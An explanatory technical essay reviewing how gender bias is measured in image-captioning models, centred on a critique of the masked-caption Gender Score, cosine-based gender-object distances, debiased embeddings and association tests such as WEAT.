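# Measuring gender bias in image-text models with masked captions and image objects

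## What the method measures and the ideas it rests on

Masked-caption audits measure gender bias in computer systems that connect pictures with language. An auditor takes a sentence that describes a photograph, hides the word that gives the person's gender, and checks which gender the remaining words and the objects in the photograph suggest. For example, one program might describe a photograph as "a woman holding an umbrella in the rain", while another lists "umbrella" among the objects in it. The auditor changes the description to "a [MASK] holding an umbrella in the rain" and measures how strongly the remaining words and the umbrella suggest a man or a woman.

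The umbrella caption alone gives no good reason to prefer "woman" or "man". If a system scores "woman" well above "man", the preference comes from regularities in its training data, and the audit is meant to measure that preference. Sabir and Padró (2023), in *Women Wearing Lipstick*, used this caption to illustrate their Gender Score, which draws on several older ideas and on a dataset known to contain more men than women.

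### Captioners, hidden words and embeddings

A captioner is a model that writes a sentence describing an image. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014) describes an early one. One neural network turns the image into a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and a start marker and computes, for each word in its vocabulary, the probability that the caption starts with it. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the second network to get probabilities for the next word, and repeats this until it picks an end marker.

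A captioner generates each word based on the words before it, so an early "man" or "woman" can influence the rest of the caption. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, found that a captioner produced "a man in a suit and tie" for photographs that showed neither a suit nor a tie. In its training captions, 433 of the 2,658 occurrences of "a man in a" continued as "a man in a suit". Masking the gender word when auditing a captioner's own output therefore does not remove that word's influence on the words that follow.

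A masked language model fills gaps in text. *BERT* (2018) introduced the best-known one. Training selects 15% of the words or word fragments in a text, replaces most of them with [MASK], and has the model predict the originals. For example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is [MASK]", and the model must predict "hairy". BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a captioner of the kind just described uses only the words before it. This matters in the umbrella sentence, where all the informative words come after the gap. BERT takes only text, so the photograph doesn't affect its guess.

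An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program learns these lists from large amounts of text, in such a way that words with similar uses end up with similar lists. A sentence embedding does the same for a whole sentence. To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose each word had only two made-up numbers: (2, 1) for "woman", (1, 2) for "man" and (3, 1) for "umbrella". For "woman" and "umbrella", the top line is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The lengths are √5 and √10, and dividing 7 by their product, about 7.07, gives a similarity of 0.99. For "man" and "umbrella", the top line is 5 and the similarity is 0.71. Doubling the umbrella's numbers to (6, 2) would change neither similarity, because only the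 direction of the list counts. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation, and negative values mean opposed directions.

Real embeddings are much longer (Karpathy and Li used 300 numbers per word), and most of the entries have no known meaning. A cosine similarity is also not a probability, so a similarity of 0.71 between "man" and "umbrella" does not mean that 71% of any group is male.

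### The COCO photographs and the people in them

Most of this research uses COCO Captions, a collection of everyday photographs with human descriptions. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), the collectors found the images on the photo site Flickr by searching for pairs drawn from 80 object categories and for various types of scene. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote the captions. They had to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without giving anyone a proper name or guessing about the past or future. None of the instructions concerned gender, so each worker decided whether to write "woman" or "person".

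The resulting dataset has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, with five captions each. The organisers kept the captions of the official test images private, so researchers usually use Karpathy and Li's split, which sets aside 5,000 of the captioned images for validation and 5,000 for testing. That leaves 113,287 for training, as *Fast Image Caption Generation with Position Alignment* (2019) reports. Sabir and Padró compare captioners on the 5,000 test images, known as the "Karpathy test split".

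COCO's usual gender figure is three men for every woman. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, give this ratio for images whose captions mention a man or a woman but not both. Later papers, including Sabir and Padró's, apply it to the whole dataset. Other counts also find more men but give smaller ratios, so three to one is best read as the high end of the estimates. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, paid workers to look at 28,315 people in the validation photographs. The workers marked 47.4% as male and 23.7% as female, or two to one, and were unsure about 26.6%. Bhargava counted training images in which all five captions describe a single person with a gendered word, and found 5,058 of men and 3,012 of women, or 1.7 to one.

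The test split has a similar skew, which makes captioners that guess gender look more accurate than they are. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, picked 500 images of women and 500 of men from it so that each object appeared about as often with women as with men. The average rate of wrong gender words rose from 7.7% on the original test images to 12.1% on the balanced ones.

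### Counting objects and genders

The simplest way to link objects with gender is to count. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the ratio that later work treats as the baseline. (The lead author is Jieyu Zhao; Dora Zhao led the 2021 study of COCO.) Write c(umbrella, man) for the number of images that have an umbrella and a man. The co-occurrence ratio toward men is then

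b(umbrella, man) = c(umbrella, man) / (c(umbrella, man) + c(umbrella, woman))

If 40 umbrella images show men and 60 show women, the ratio is 40 / 100 = 0.40. A ratio of 0.5 means the counts are equal, and a higher ratio means there are more cases for men. The same calculation works on captions written by a model. When Sabir and Padró counted how often objects appeared with gender words in one captioner's output, they found 792 cases for men and 408 for women, a ratio of 792 / 1,200 = 0.66.

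In COCO, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues kept the 66 object types that appear often enough with people. Of these, 86.6% leaned toward men, and the average ratio was 0.65. Snowboards and boats were among the more male objects, while knives, forks and spoons leaned toward women. Tang and colleagues repeated the calculation on all 80 categories and also got an average of 0.65.

One weakness of the ratio is that it mixes an object's own link to gender with the general surplus of men in the data. Burns and colleagues report 0.946 women for every man in images that go with the word "kitchen", which gives a ratio toward men of 0.51, close to parity. Yet their data has about three men for every woman, so kitchens are nearly three times as common among the images of women as among the images of men. An object can therefore appear with equal numbers of men and women, giving a ratio of 0.5, and still be strongly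 associated with women.

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues also compared such ratios in the training data with those in a model's predictions on new images. If an object or activity already leaned toward one gender in the training data and the predictions lean further the same way, they call this bias amplification. In their main example, from a different dataset called imSitu, women filled 66% of the cooking roles in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. The average for COCO objects was much smaller, 0.036, though it reached 0.081 for objects with a training ratio above 0.7. Umbrellas show the same pattern in captions. Burns and colleagues found that 40% of the human captions that mention a person and an umbrella have a female word, compared with 64% of those from a standard captioner.

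*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that a model that treats men and women differently does not amplify bias if its rates match the training data. A captioner that reproduced a three-to-one skew exactly would score zero for amplification. The 2017 measure also does not show the direction of influence. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Wang and Russakovsky, separates the effect of a person's gender on the predicted activity or object from the effect of the activity or object on the predicted gender. When Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in the test images, the surroundings had more influence on predicted gender, since the model had little other information to use. The masked umbrella caption is a case of this kind, but with the person removed from the text instead of the image.

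Counting labelled objects also misses anything that nobody has labelled. *DPA* (2024) makes this point about balanced datasets, where each labelled object appears equally often with men and women, but something unlabelled can still reveal a person's gender.

### Three things that go by the name of bias

Researchers use "bias" for a skew in the data, an association inside a model, and a wrong or unwarranted gender in an output. The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

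Tang and colleagues found that 90% of the surfboard images in COCO contain only men. A captioner that described the people in every surfboard image correctly would write "man" about nine times in ten, so its co-occurrence ratio would be very high even though its error rate was zero. A skewed ratio in a captioner's output is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the captioner infers gender from objects.

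A model has an association when it tends to link, say, umbrellas with women, whether or not this affects its output. Correct answers can conceal the association, since a captioner that strongly links umbrellas with women would appear very accurate on photographs of women with umbrellas. Burns and colleagues show an example of what they call being right for the wrong reasons. A captioner chose the correct gender word for a photograph, but a heat map of the image regions behind that choice highlighted areas away from the person.

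It is easy to identify a caption as wrong when the person is clearly visible and the caption names the other gender. It is harder to identify captions that name a gender the image doesn't support, because human captions do this too. In one of Bhargava's examples from COCO, the image doesn't reveal the gender of a person sitting on a pier with a red umbrella, but three of the five annotators wrote "woman" and two wrote "person". For a blurry motorcycle stunt, three wrote "man". Bhargava also found 615 training images in which annotators contradicted each other about the gender of a single person. An audit that treats human captions as the truth will therefore sometimes mark a cautious "person" as a miss and a stereotyped guess as correct.

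The masked umbrella sentence most directly tests a model's associations. Because the word for the person is masked, the sentence alone has no right answer, and a preference for "woman" can be judged an error only by checking the photograph.

### What binary labels leave out

All of these counts depend on classifying people as men or women by appearance, without asking the people themselves. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues labeled an image "man" if any of its five captions mentioned a man and "woman" if any mentioned a woman, and they discarded images whose captions mentioned both. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, uses the same labels and warns that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from an image.

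The scheme has no category for non-binary people. It also excludes images that show both a man and a woman, and images whose captions mention only a "person". The remaining labels are less reliable than they appear. Dora Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 caption-based labels with their workers' judgements. The two agreed in 66.3% of cases and contradicted each other in only 1.4%, but in the other 32.3% the workers' labels gave no reliable single gender, often because the person was too small or the image showed people of both genders. The workers disagreed with each other most about children, people with obscured faces, and people who do not fit the stereotype, such as women with short hair. Only 2.2% of people ended up without a consensus label, but losing people who do not fit stereotypes weakens a study of stereotypes.

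Sabir and Padró use the binary labels while acknowledging that these oversimplify gender, and they also use the neutral word "person" for comparison. Their method represents the photograph by the object words that image classifiers extract from it, called the visual context. From these words and the caption they compute three things. The gender-object distance is the cosine similarity between a gender word, or a gendered caption, and an object; despite the name, a higher value means closer. The Gender Score is a language model's probability for a gendered caption, revised according to how similar the caption is to the objects in the image. Masked gender estimation hides the gender word, scores the caption once with "man" and once with "woman", and predicts the word with the higher score.

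## From image objects to gender-object cosine distances

Three existing image models produce the object words that represent the photograph. ResNet-152 is a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, can compare an image with any set of written labels. The third model, a version of the object detector Faster R-CNN, finds regions that may contain an object and scores each one against COCO's 80 object categories. Sabir and Padró take the top three labels from each model, up to nine per image, and leave out "person".

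Two filters then shorten the list. The first removes labels with a probability below 0.2. This threshold is harder to meet for ResNet-152 than for the detector. ResNet-152 divides a total probability of 1 among its 1,000 categories, so its second and third labels can both reach 0.2 only if the first is no higher than 0.6. The detector scores each region separately and can give high scores to many objects at once.

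The second filter uses the cosine similarity between the labels themselves. Sabir and Padró describe it as a vote between the classifiers, which would keep labels that agree and drop those that don't. But the method comes from an earlier paper, *Visual Semantic Relatedness Dataset for Image Captioning* (Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and Padró, 2023), which uses the same step to remove duplicates and so would drop labels that are too similar. Anyone repeating the method would have to check the published code to see which description is right. The models have also changed since *Belief Revision based Caption Re-ranker with Visual Semantic Information* (Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and colleagues, 2022), which used ResNet-152 alone for the training images.

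The later steps use only words, not pixels. The scoring step takes "umbrella" and a caption as input, so a photograph of a man with an umbrella and one of a woman with an umbrella can produce the same list. This suits an audit of the umbrella's associations, but it also means that no later step can correct a false label. In one example from the Sabir and colleagues dataset, a woman in a striped sweater raises her arms while a kite flies overhead, and the labels are "parachute", "volleyball" and "pole". A score for this image would partly measure how strongly language models link women with volleyball. For a photograph of women eating watermelon on a marble bench, the labels are "fountain", "sax" and "oboe". A vote might not catch this error, since a saxophone and an oboe are similar. Sabir and Padró accept that false labels make the bias estimate inaccurate, but they give no error rate.

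Leaving out "person" doesn't remove all information about the people. The remaining labels include "ballplayer" and many kinds of clothing. An image of two women walking with parasols has the labels "kimono", "umbrella" and "trench coat". A link between "woman" and "umbrella" is much harder to justify than one between "woman" and "kimono", which partly reflects who wears kimonos.

### From object words to cosines

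At the word level, the gender-object distance compares the embedding of a gender word with that of an object. Sabir and Padró compute it with four sets of word embeddings. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are standard sets learned from large amounts of text, and GN-GloVe is a version of GloVe designed to have weaker gender associations. None of the four was trained on COCO's photographs, so a word-level distance reflects how people use words such as "woman" and "umbrella" in general text. COCO only determines which objects enter the average.

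These embeddings have one list of numbers per word, but many object labels have two words. Sabir and Padró report "walking", "sleeping" and "teddy" among the most frequent objects under GloVe, and "can" and "go" among those under GN-GloVe. These are probably pieces of labels such as "walking stick", "sleeping bag" and "go-kart". If so, some of the word-level results reflect the gender associations of words like "walking" rather than those of objects.

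At the caption level, the method compares the object with a whole caption instead of a gender word. It compares "umbrella" with "a woman holding an umbrella in the rain", then with the same caption using "man". Sabir and Padró use three kinds of sentence embeddings for this. SBERT (Sentence-BERT) is a version of BERT adapted to produce comparable sentence embeddings. SimCSE is trained to bring the embeddings of related sentences closer together and push those of unrelated ones apart, and InfoCSE adds a masked-word task to SimCSE. Since both captions contain "umbrella", much of their similarity to the object has nothing to do with gender.

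Calling this similarity a "distance" can mislead readers, because many programs define cosine distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. A reader who assumed the published numbers followed that definition would reverse every result, for example by taking an object with 0.31 for "man" and 0.27 for "woman" to be closer to "woman".

### Ratios of small and negative numbers

To summarise the cosines, Sabir and Padró reuse the form of the co-occurrence ratio, with cosines in place of counts:

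ratio toward men = s(object, man) / (s(object, man) + s(object, woman))

Here s is the gender-object distance. A second ratio compares each gender with the neutral word:

ratio to "person" = s(object, man) / s(object, person), and likewise for "woman"

With counts, the first ratio always lies between 0 and 1. Cosines can be negative, and then the ratio can go wrong in several ways. The numbers in this table are made up:

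| Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Difference | Ratio toward men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 | undefined |
| −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, although the second difference is tiny and could easily be noise. In the third row the ratio is above 1, and in the fourth it requires dividing by zero. The last row is the most misleading because the object is closer to "man" but the ratio indicates a lean toward women. Such cases arise in practice. Sabir and Padró mention captions with a cosine of zero or below, for which their full score uses only the language model's probability.

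The ratio to "person" has the same weakness. Under GN-GloVe, the average COCO object has a cosine of 0.055 with "man" and 0.032 with "person", which gives a ratio of 1.7. If the cosine with "person" were 0.02 lower, the ratio would be 4.6.

### The training-set results

Sabir and Padró averaged the distances over the objects in the training images of COCO and of Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs. The first three columns of numbers are for COCO:

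| Embedding | Man | Woman | Person | Ratio toward men, COCO | Ratio toward men, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GloVe | 0.175 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| fastText | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SBERT | 0.155 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| SimCSE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
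| InfoCSE | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The gender bias measured in COCO depends on the embedding, even though the photographs are the same. Word2vec shows a slight lean toward women, GloVe parity, and SimCSE a clear lean toward men. Moving from words to captions explains only part of the difference, because InfoCSE, an extension of SimCSE that also works on captions, has a ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for SimCSE. Objects are closer to the neutral word "person" than to either gender word under SimCSE, but furthest from it under the other six embeddings.

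None of the ratios is close to the 0.65 or so that researchers get by counting objects and genders in COCO. The gap is much larger for some objects. Sabir and colleagues counted 80 cases of "surfboard" with "man", 10 with "woman" and 820 with "person" in their training data, which gives a ratio of 0.88 when "person" is left out. The cosines and the counts measure different things, so neither result refutes the other, and a ratio of 0.50 under GloVe is not evidence that COCO's captions are balanced.

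Each published ratio matches one average cosine divided by the sum of both, truncated instead of rounded. For SimCSE, 0.137 / (0.137 + 0.093) is 0.596, which appears as 0.59. Objects with opposite leanings therefore cancel out. Suppose a dataset had only two objects, a lipstick with cosines of 0.1 for "man" and 0.3 for "woman", and a necktie with 0.3 and 0.1. Both averages would be 0.2 and the ratio would be 0.50, even though each object is strongly associated with one gender. The published averages come without any measure of how much individual objects vary.

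### The comparison with GN-GloVe

GloVe and GN-GloVe both give a ratio of 0.50 on COCO and 0.53 for bicycles. Sabir and Padró conclude from this that most objects had little gender bias to begin with. They reason that if objects had strong gender associations, an embedding that balances gender should give a different ratio.

The averages can't support this. GloVe's average ratio was already 0.50, so debiasing could not bring it closer to balance. The average would be 0.50 if the objects were all neutral, but also if they leaned strongly in opposite directions and cancelled out.

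The bicycle example is better because it concerns a single object, but the ratio doesn't show what changed. Under GloVe, "bicycle" has cosines of 0.31 with "man" and 0.27 with "woman". Under GN-GloVe they are 0.15 and 0.13. Debiasing therefore halved the bias as measured by the difference between the cosines, from 0.04 to 0.02, but the ratio stayed at 0.53 because both cosines fell in proportion.

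GN-GloVe is also a poor standard of neutrality. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, built it by reserving one number in each word's vector for gender. Training pushes that number apart for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". In the remaining numbers, it estimates a gender direction by averaging the differences between male words and their female counterparts, and penalises neutral words more the further they point along that direction.

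GN-GloVe reduces gender associations without eliminating them. Zhao and colleagues measured how far occupation words lean along the line from "she" to "he". The average fell 35%, from 0.080 in GloVe to 0.052 in GN-GloVe. An older method, which removes the gender direction from finished embeddings, reduced it to 0.019. They also tested a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "he" means the CEO or the receptionist. With GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that reversed it. With GN-GloVe, the gap was 20.5 points, or 16.1 when they left out the number reserved for gender. Sabir and Padró do not specify whether they left it out.

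Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Lipstick on a Pig*, arguing that such methods mostly hide bias. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to ordinary GloVe, excluding words like "mother" that have a gender by definition. They then used a program to sort the GN-GloVe versions of these words into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original genders for 85.6% of the words, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 96.53% accuracy using GN-GloVe and 98.65% using ordinary GloVe.

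Debiasing changes how a word relates to "he" and "she" but leaves most of its other relations unchanged. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The word-level gender-object distance misses these indirect associations because it is a cosine with a gender word. GloVe and GN-GloVe could therefore give identical distances for an object with strong indirect links to one gender.

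Gonen and Goldberg chose words because they were strongly gendered and did not study objects in photographs, so their results don't show that bicycles have a hidden gender association. Sabir and Padró may well be right that only some objects, such as lipstick, have a strong association. To show this, they would need to report how far individual objects depart from parity before and after debiasing, and to check each object's neighbours as well as its cosines with "man" and "woman".

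### What a cosine between embeddings can show

The choice of word pair to represent gender makes a big difference, and "man" and "woman" are only one option. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested 320 professions in word2vec with ten pairs, including "she" and "he". One of their measures subtracts a word's cosine with one gender word from its cosine with the other, so it uses the same two numbers as the ratio toward men. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. Small changes to a word also mattered. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. The measures did not do well even on animal names such as "lioness", whose gender is part of their meaning. The slight lean toward women under word2vec could therefore easily reverse with "he" and "she".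 Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, examined consistency across random seeds, scoring rules and word choices, and urged researchers to be more critical of these measures.

A more basic problem is that the cosines may not be unique. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that learn two sets of lists of numbers, for example one for users and one for films, and multiply them together to make predictions. If the first number in every list is divided by ten in one set and multiplied by ten in the other, the predictions stay the same but the cosines within each set change. In the made-up embeddings from earlier, "woman" is (2, 1), "man" is (1, 2) and "umbrella" is (3, 1). The umbrella's cosines are 0.99 with "woman" and 0.71 with "man", so the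 ratio toward men is 0.42. Dividing the first number by ten gives (0.2, 1), (0.1, 2) and (0.3, 1). The cosines become 1.00 and 0.97, and the ratio rises to 0.49. The apparent bias almost vanishes, although a model of this kind would make the same predictions as before.

Steck and colleagues proved this for one common way of training linear models. Another way gives unique cosines, though not necessarily meaningful ones. They expect similar or worse trouble in deep networks but did not test any. GloVe also learns by fitting products of two sets of lists of numbers, one for words and one for their contexts, so in principle it has the same freedom. This does not establish how much that freedom affects real GloVe cosines.

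Word frequency is another source of distortion. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate how similar people judge frequent words to be. If "man" is more common than "woman" in the training text, some of the difference between their cosines could come from frequency rather than the object.

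Some encoders also produce embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Any two sentences then have a fairly high cosine, which pushes the ratio toward 0.5. For example, cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 give a ratio of 0.60. Adding 0.40 to both lowers the ratio to 0.54, although the difference is still 0.10. *Women Wearing Lipstick* compares ratios across seven embeddings without adjusting for this. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether an encoder's geometry makes cosine similarity reliable.

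Changing one word in a caption has little effect on its sentence embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences that differ by two words and have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them, which reverses its meaning, raised the cosine to 0.98. Captions that differ only in "man" and "woman" are likely to be close together too. If their cosine with each other is 0.98, their cosines with any object can differ by at most 0.20, however strong the stereotype. The average differences in the COCO results are much smaller, from 0.011 for InfoCSE to 0.044 for SimCSE.

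Finally, a cosine combines everything two words have in common into one number. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) showed how to rewrite it as a sum over separate axes of meaning, many of which people can interpret. "Woman" and "lipstick" might both score highly on an axis for fashion, and "man" and "bicycle" on one for outdoor activities. A breakdown like this could help an auditor see why an object is closer to one gender word, which the gender-object distance alone doesn't show.

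### Embedding association tests

Researchers who study bias in embeddings more often use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. Like the gender-object distance it starts from cosines, but it uses sets of words and subtracts instead of dividing. For a word w, a set A of male words and a set B of female words, the association is

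s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The test then compares two groups of words, say X for sports equipment and Y for kitchen equipment. The effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across X and Y

A permutation test shuffles the words between X and Y many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original ones. The gender-object distance has no such test, so we cannot tell whether a ratio of 0.51 differs from 0.50 by more than chance. WEAT also uses several gender words, which makes its result less dependent on the pair "man" and "woman", and it subtracts cosines, which works even when they are negative. However, WEAT needs two groups of objects chosen in advance, while the gender-object distance works for any single object in a photograph.

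A large WEAT effect size means that the two groups of words separate cleanly, not that the bias is strong. Suppose every word in X has an association of +0.01 and every word in Y has −0.01. The standard deviation is 0.01 and d is 2. If the associations were +0.3 and −0.3, d would still be 2. *The SAME score* (2022) warns against using the effect size to quantify bias and repeats a point from earlier work, that WEAT cannot prove the absence of bias. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), WEAT results aren't comparable between different embeddings, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes comparability a formal requirement for any score of this type. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports that scores computed on embeddings don't correlate with bias in the systems that use them,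 and this applies to the gender-object distance at least as much as to WEAT.

Both measures so far use text alone. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) extended WEAT to ViLBERT and VisualBERT, two vision-language models that embed a word differently depending on the image shown with it. They collected 10,228 images to test whether an image that contradicts a stereotype weakens the stereotyped association. They first measured the association between gender and occupation across images of both men and women. Then they compared "man" only with images of men in each occupation, and "woman" only with images of women. For word embeddings, the effect size fell from 1.80 to 1.77 in ViLBERT and from 0.91 to 0.79 in VisualBERT, so images that contradicted the stereotype, such as one of a female lawyer, made little difference in either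 model.

In a third experiment, Ross and colleagues compared images that support a stereotype with images that contradict it, and concluded that the bias comes mostly from language. That experiment is harder to interpret because its formula adds absolute values, yet several reported results are negative. The results also depend on the source of the images. The effect sizes above come from Google Images, but with images from COCO, VisualBERT's effect size for occupations in the first experiment was −0.07. COCO was so unbalanced that it had enough images for only two of the tests. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) repeats the conclusion about language but also cites a finding that WEAT is unsuitable for vision-language models. If the conclusion holds, replacing the photograph with words loses less than one might expect, at least for models of that generation.

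Association tests can also be checked against facts outside the model. In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) had CLIP assign occupations to photographs of men and women from image searches in nine world regions, and used WEAT to score the gender associations of those occupations. Occupations with stronger male associations tended to have higher median salaries in the United States (a correlation of 0.68) and smaller shares of women workers (−0.78). *Women Wearing Lipstick* has no comparable check for its word-level distances. The effect size for occupations is less certain because *Multimodal Bias* gives it as 1.47 in the results table and 1.96 in the text. Mandal and colleagues also note that WEAT only handles concepts that come in pairs, so it can't measure bias concerning non-binary people.

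The same researchers adapted the test to programs that generate images. *Measuring Bias in Multimodal Models* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) defines the Multimodal Composite Association Score (MCAS) as the sum of four WEAT-style associations. These pair gender, represented by words or by generated images of men and women, with a target such as a CEO, represented by the prompt or by the images generated from it. CLIP supplies the embeddings for all four. A positive total means an association with men. "CEO" scored 0.080 for DALL-E 2 and 0.074 for Stable Diffusion, and "make-up kit" scored −0.118 and −0.159.

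MCAS includes generated images in the measurement, unlike the gender-object distance, but it lacks WEAT's significance test. Mandal and colleagues label lathes "female" for DALL-E 2 (−0.005) and "male" for Stable Diffusion (0.003), although both scores are practically zero. Their average of −0.98 for Stable Diffusion's female-leaning occupations also appears to be a misprint, because the five individual scores average −0.098. The error carries over into the overall average for female-leaning terms, which should be about −0.08 instead of −0.30. That is still further from zero than the 0.04 for male-leaning terms, so their finding of stronger associations for women still holds, but the difference is much smaller than in the published figures.

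## How the Gender Score turns similarity into probability

For the umbrella photograph, the Gender Score starts with a number for how predictable the caption "a woman holding an umbrella in the rain" is as text, then raises it if the caption is similar to the word "umbrella". It repeats this with "man" in place of "woman" and compares the two results. The formula for raising the number comes from research on human reasoning, where its inputs had different meanings.

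### Tigers, kittens and jaguars

In *Probability from similarity*, Blok, Medin and Osherson (2003) proposed using similarity to estimate conditional probabilities when there is no record of past cases. A conditional probability is the chance that one statement is true given that another is. For example, someone who learns that hogs have trichromatic vision (three kinds of colour receptor) will be almost certain that pigs have it too, because hogs and pigs are so alike.

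Sabir and colleagues, who applied the formula to image captions in 2022, explain it with another example. Suppose the question is whether jaguars can bite through wire, and someone learns that tigers can. The formula is

P(jaguars, given tigers) = P(jaguars)^α

α = [(1 − sim) / (1 + sim)]^(1 − P(tigers))

P(jaguars) and P(tigers) are the probabilities that each animal can do it, before the news about tigers. The similarity between the two animals, sim, runs from 0 to 1. Raising a probability to a power below 1 makes it larger, so a smaller α means a bigger revision. The inputs in this table are made up, and the probability for jaguars starts at 0.50:

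| News | Similarity to jaguars | Probability before the news | α | New probability for jaguars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers can bite through wire | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Kittens can bite through wire | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Pigeons can bite through wire | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Tigers are very similar to jaguars, but the news about them is unsurprising, so it barely changes the belief about jaguars. The news about kittens is surprising and has a larger effect despite the lower similarity. News about pigeons would be even more surprising, but pigeons are too unlike jaguars for it to have much effect. Sabir and colleagues describe the kitten case as a reason to revise beliefs about kittens, though the formula revises only the belief about jaguars.

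Blok and colleagues chose the formula because it gives sensible results at the extremes. As similarity approaches 1, so does the new probability. The probability stays the same if the similarity is 0 or if the new information was already certain. For example, learning that newborn elephants weigh at least an ounce does not change the probability that newborn rats do. Other formulas would also meet these conditions, and Blok and colleagues call theirs the simplest that occurred to them.

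The formula only covers evidence that supports the conclusion, and the user has to know in advance whether it does. If Dell's sales rise next year, HP's sales may seem more likely to rise too. But if Dell's market share rises, HP's market share seems less likely to rise, although the two companies are just as similar. Blok and colleagues therefore give separate formulas for contrary evidence. They also stress that which kind of similarity matters depends on the question. For example, Texas Technical Institute and Texas Bible College are similar in location but not in curriculum.

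In their first experiment, 18 students considered whether over 60% of the graduates of various universities would earn more than $50,000 a year in their first job. The students rated how similar the universities were and how probable each statement was, both alone and given that it held for another university. For the 20 cases that were conditional on one other university, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the students' average answers. This is good evidence that the formula describes how people reason from their own similarity ratings, but not that it works with cosines and language-model probabilities.

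### The caption re-ranker

Many captioners produce a list of candidate captions and output the one they rate highest. In 2022, Sabir and colleagues used the formula to re-rank the top 20 captions. The caption replaced the statement about jaguars, and an object label replaced the news about tigers. When the labels included "candle", for example, the re-ranker picked "a baby sitting in front of a birthday cake".

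In their slides, Sabir and colleagues assume that visual context can only raise a caption's probability. This assumption does little harm in re-ranking, where only the order of the candidates matters.

In tests that did not concern gender, Sabir and colleagues tried eight versions on two captioners, and the gains were small. They used CIDEr, a standard measure of how well a caption matches human ones. For a captioner based on ViLBERT, CIDEr was 1.115 before re-ranking and between 1.115 and 1.137 with seven of the versions. The eighth reached 1.234 but did worse than the original captioner on three other quality measures. For the second captioner, the best version raised CIDEr from 1.247 to 1.250, and six of the eight lowered it.

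### The three inputs of the Gender Score

Sabir and Padró kept the formula and applied it to captions with a gender word:

revised probability = P(caption)^α

α = [(1 − sim) / (1 + sim)]^(1 − P(object))

The Gender Score for men is the average revised probability over the captions that contain "man", and the score for women is the average over the captions that contain "woman".

P(caption) comes from GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. The probability of a sentence would be the product of these predicted probabilities, but Sabir and Padró use their mean because it gave better results. The mean hides much of a model's gender preference. Suppose a caption has three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, and the second word is "man". If replacing "man" with "woman" lowered the second probability to 0.005 and left the others the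 same, the product would halve, giving a ratio toward men of 0.67. The mean would fall only from 0.203 to 0.202, giving a ratio of 0.50.

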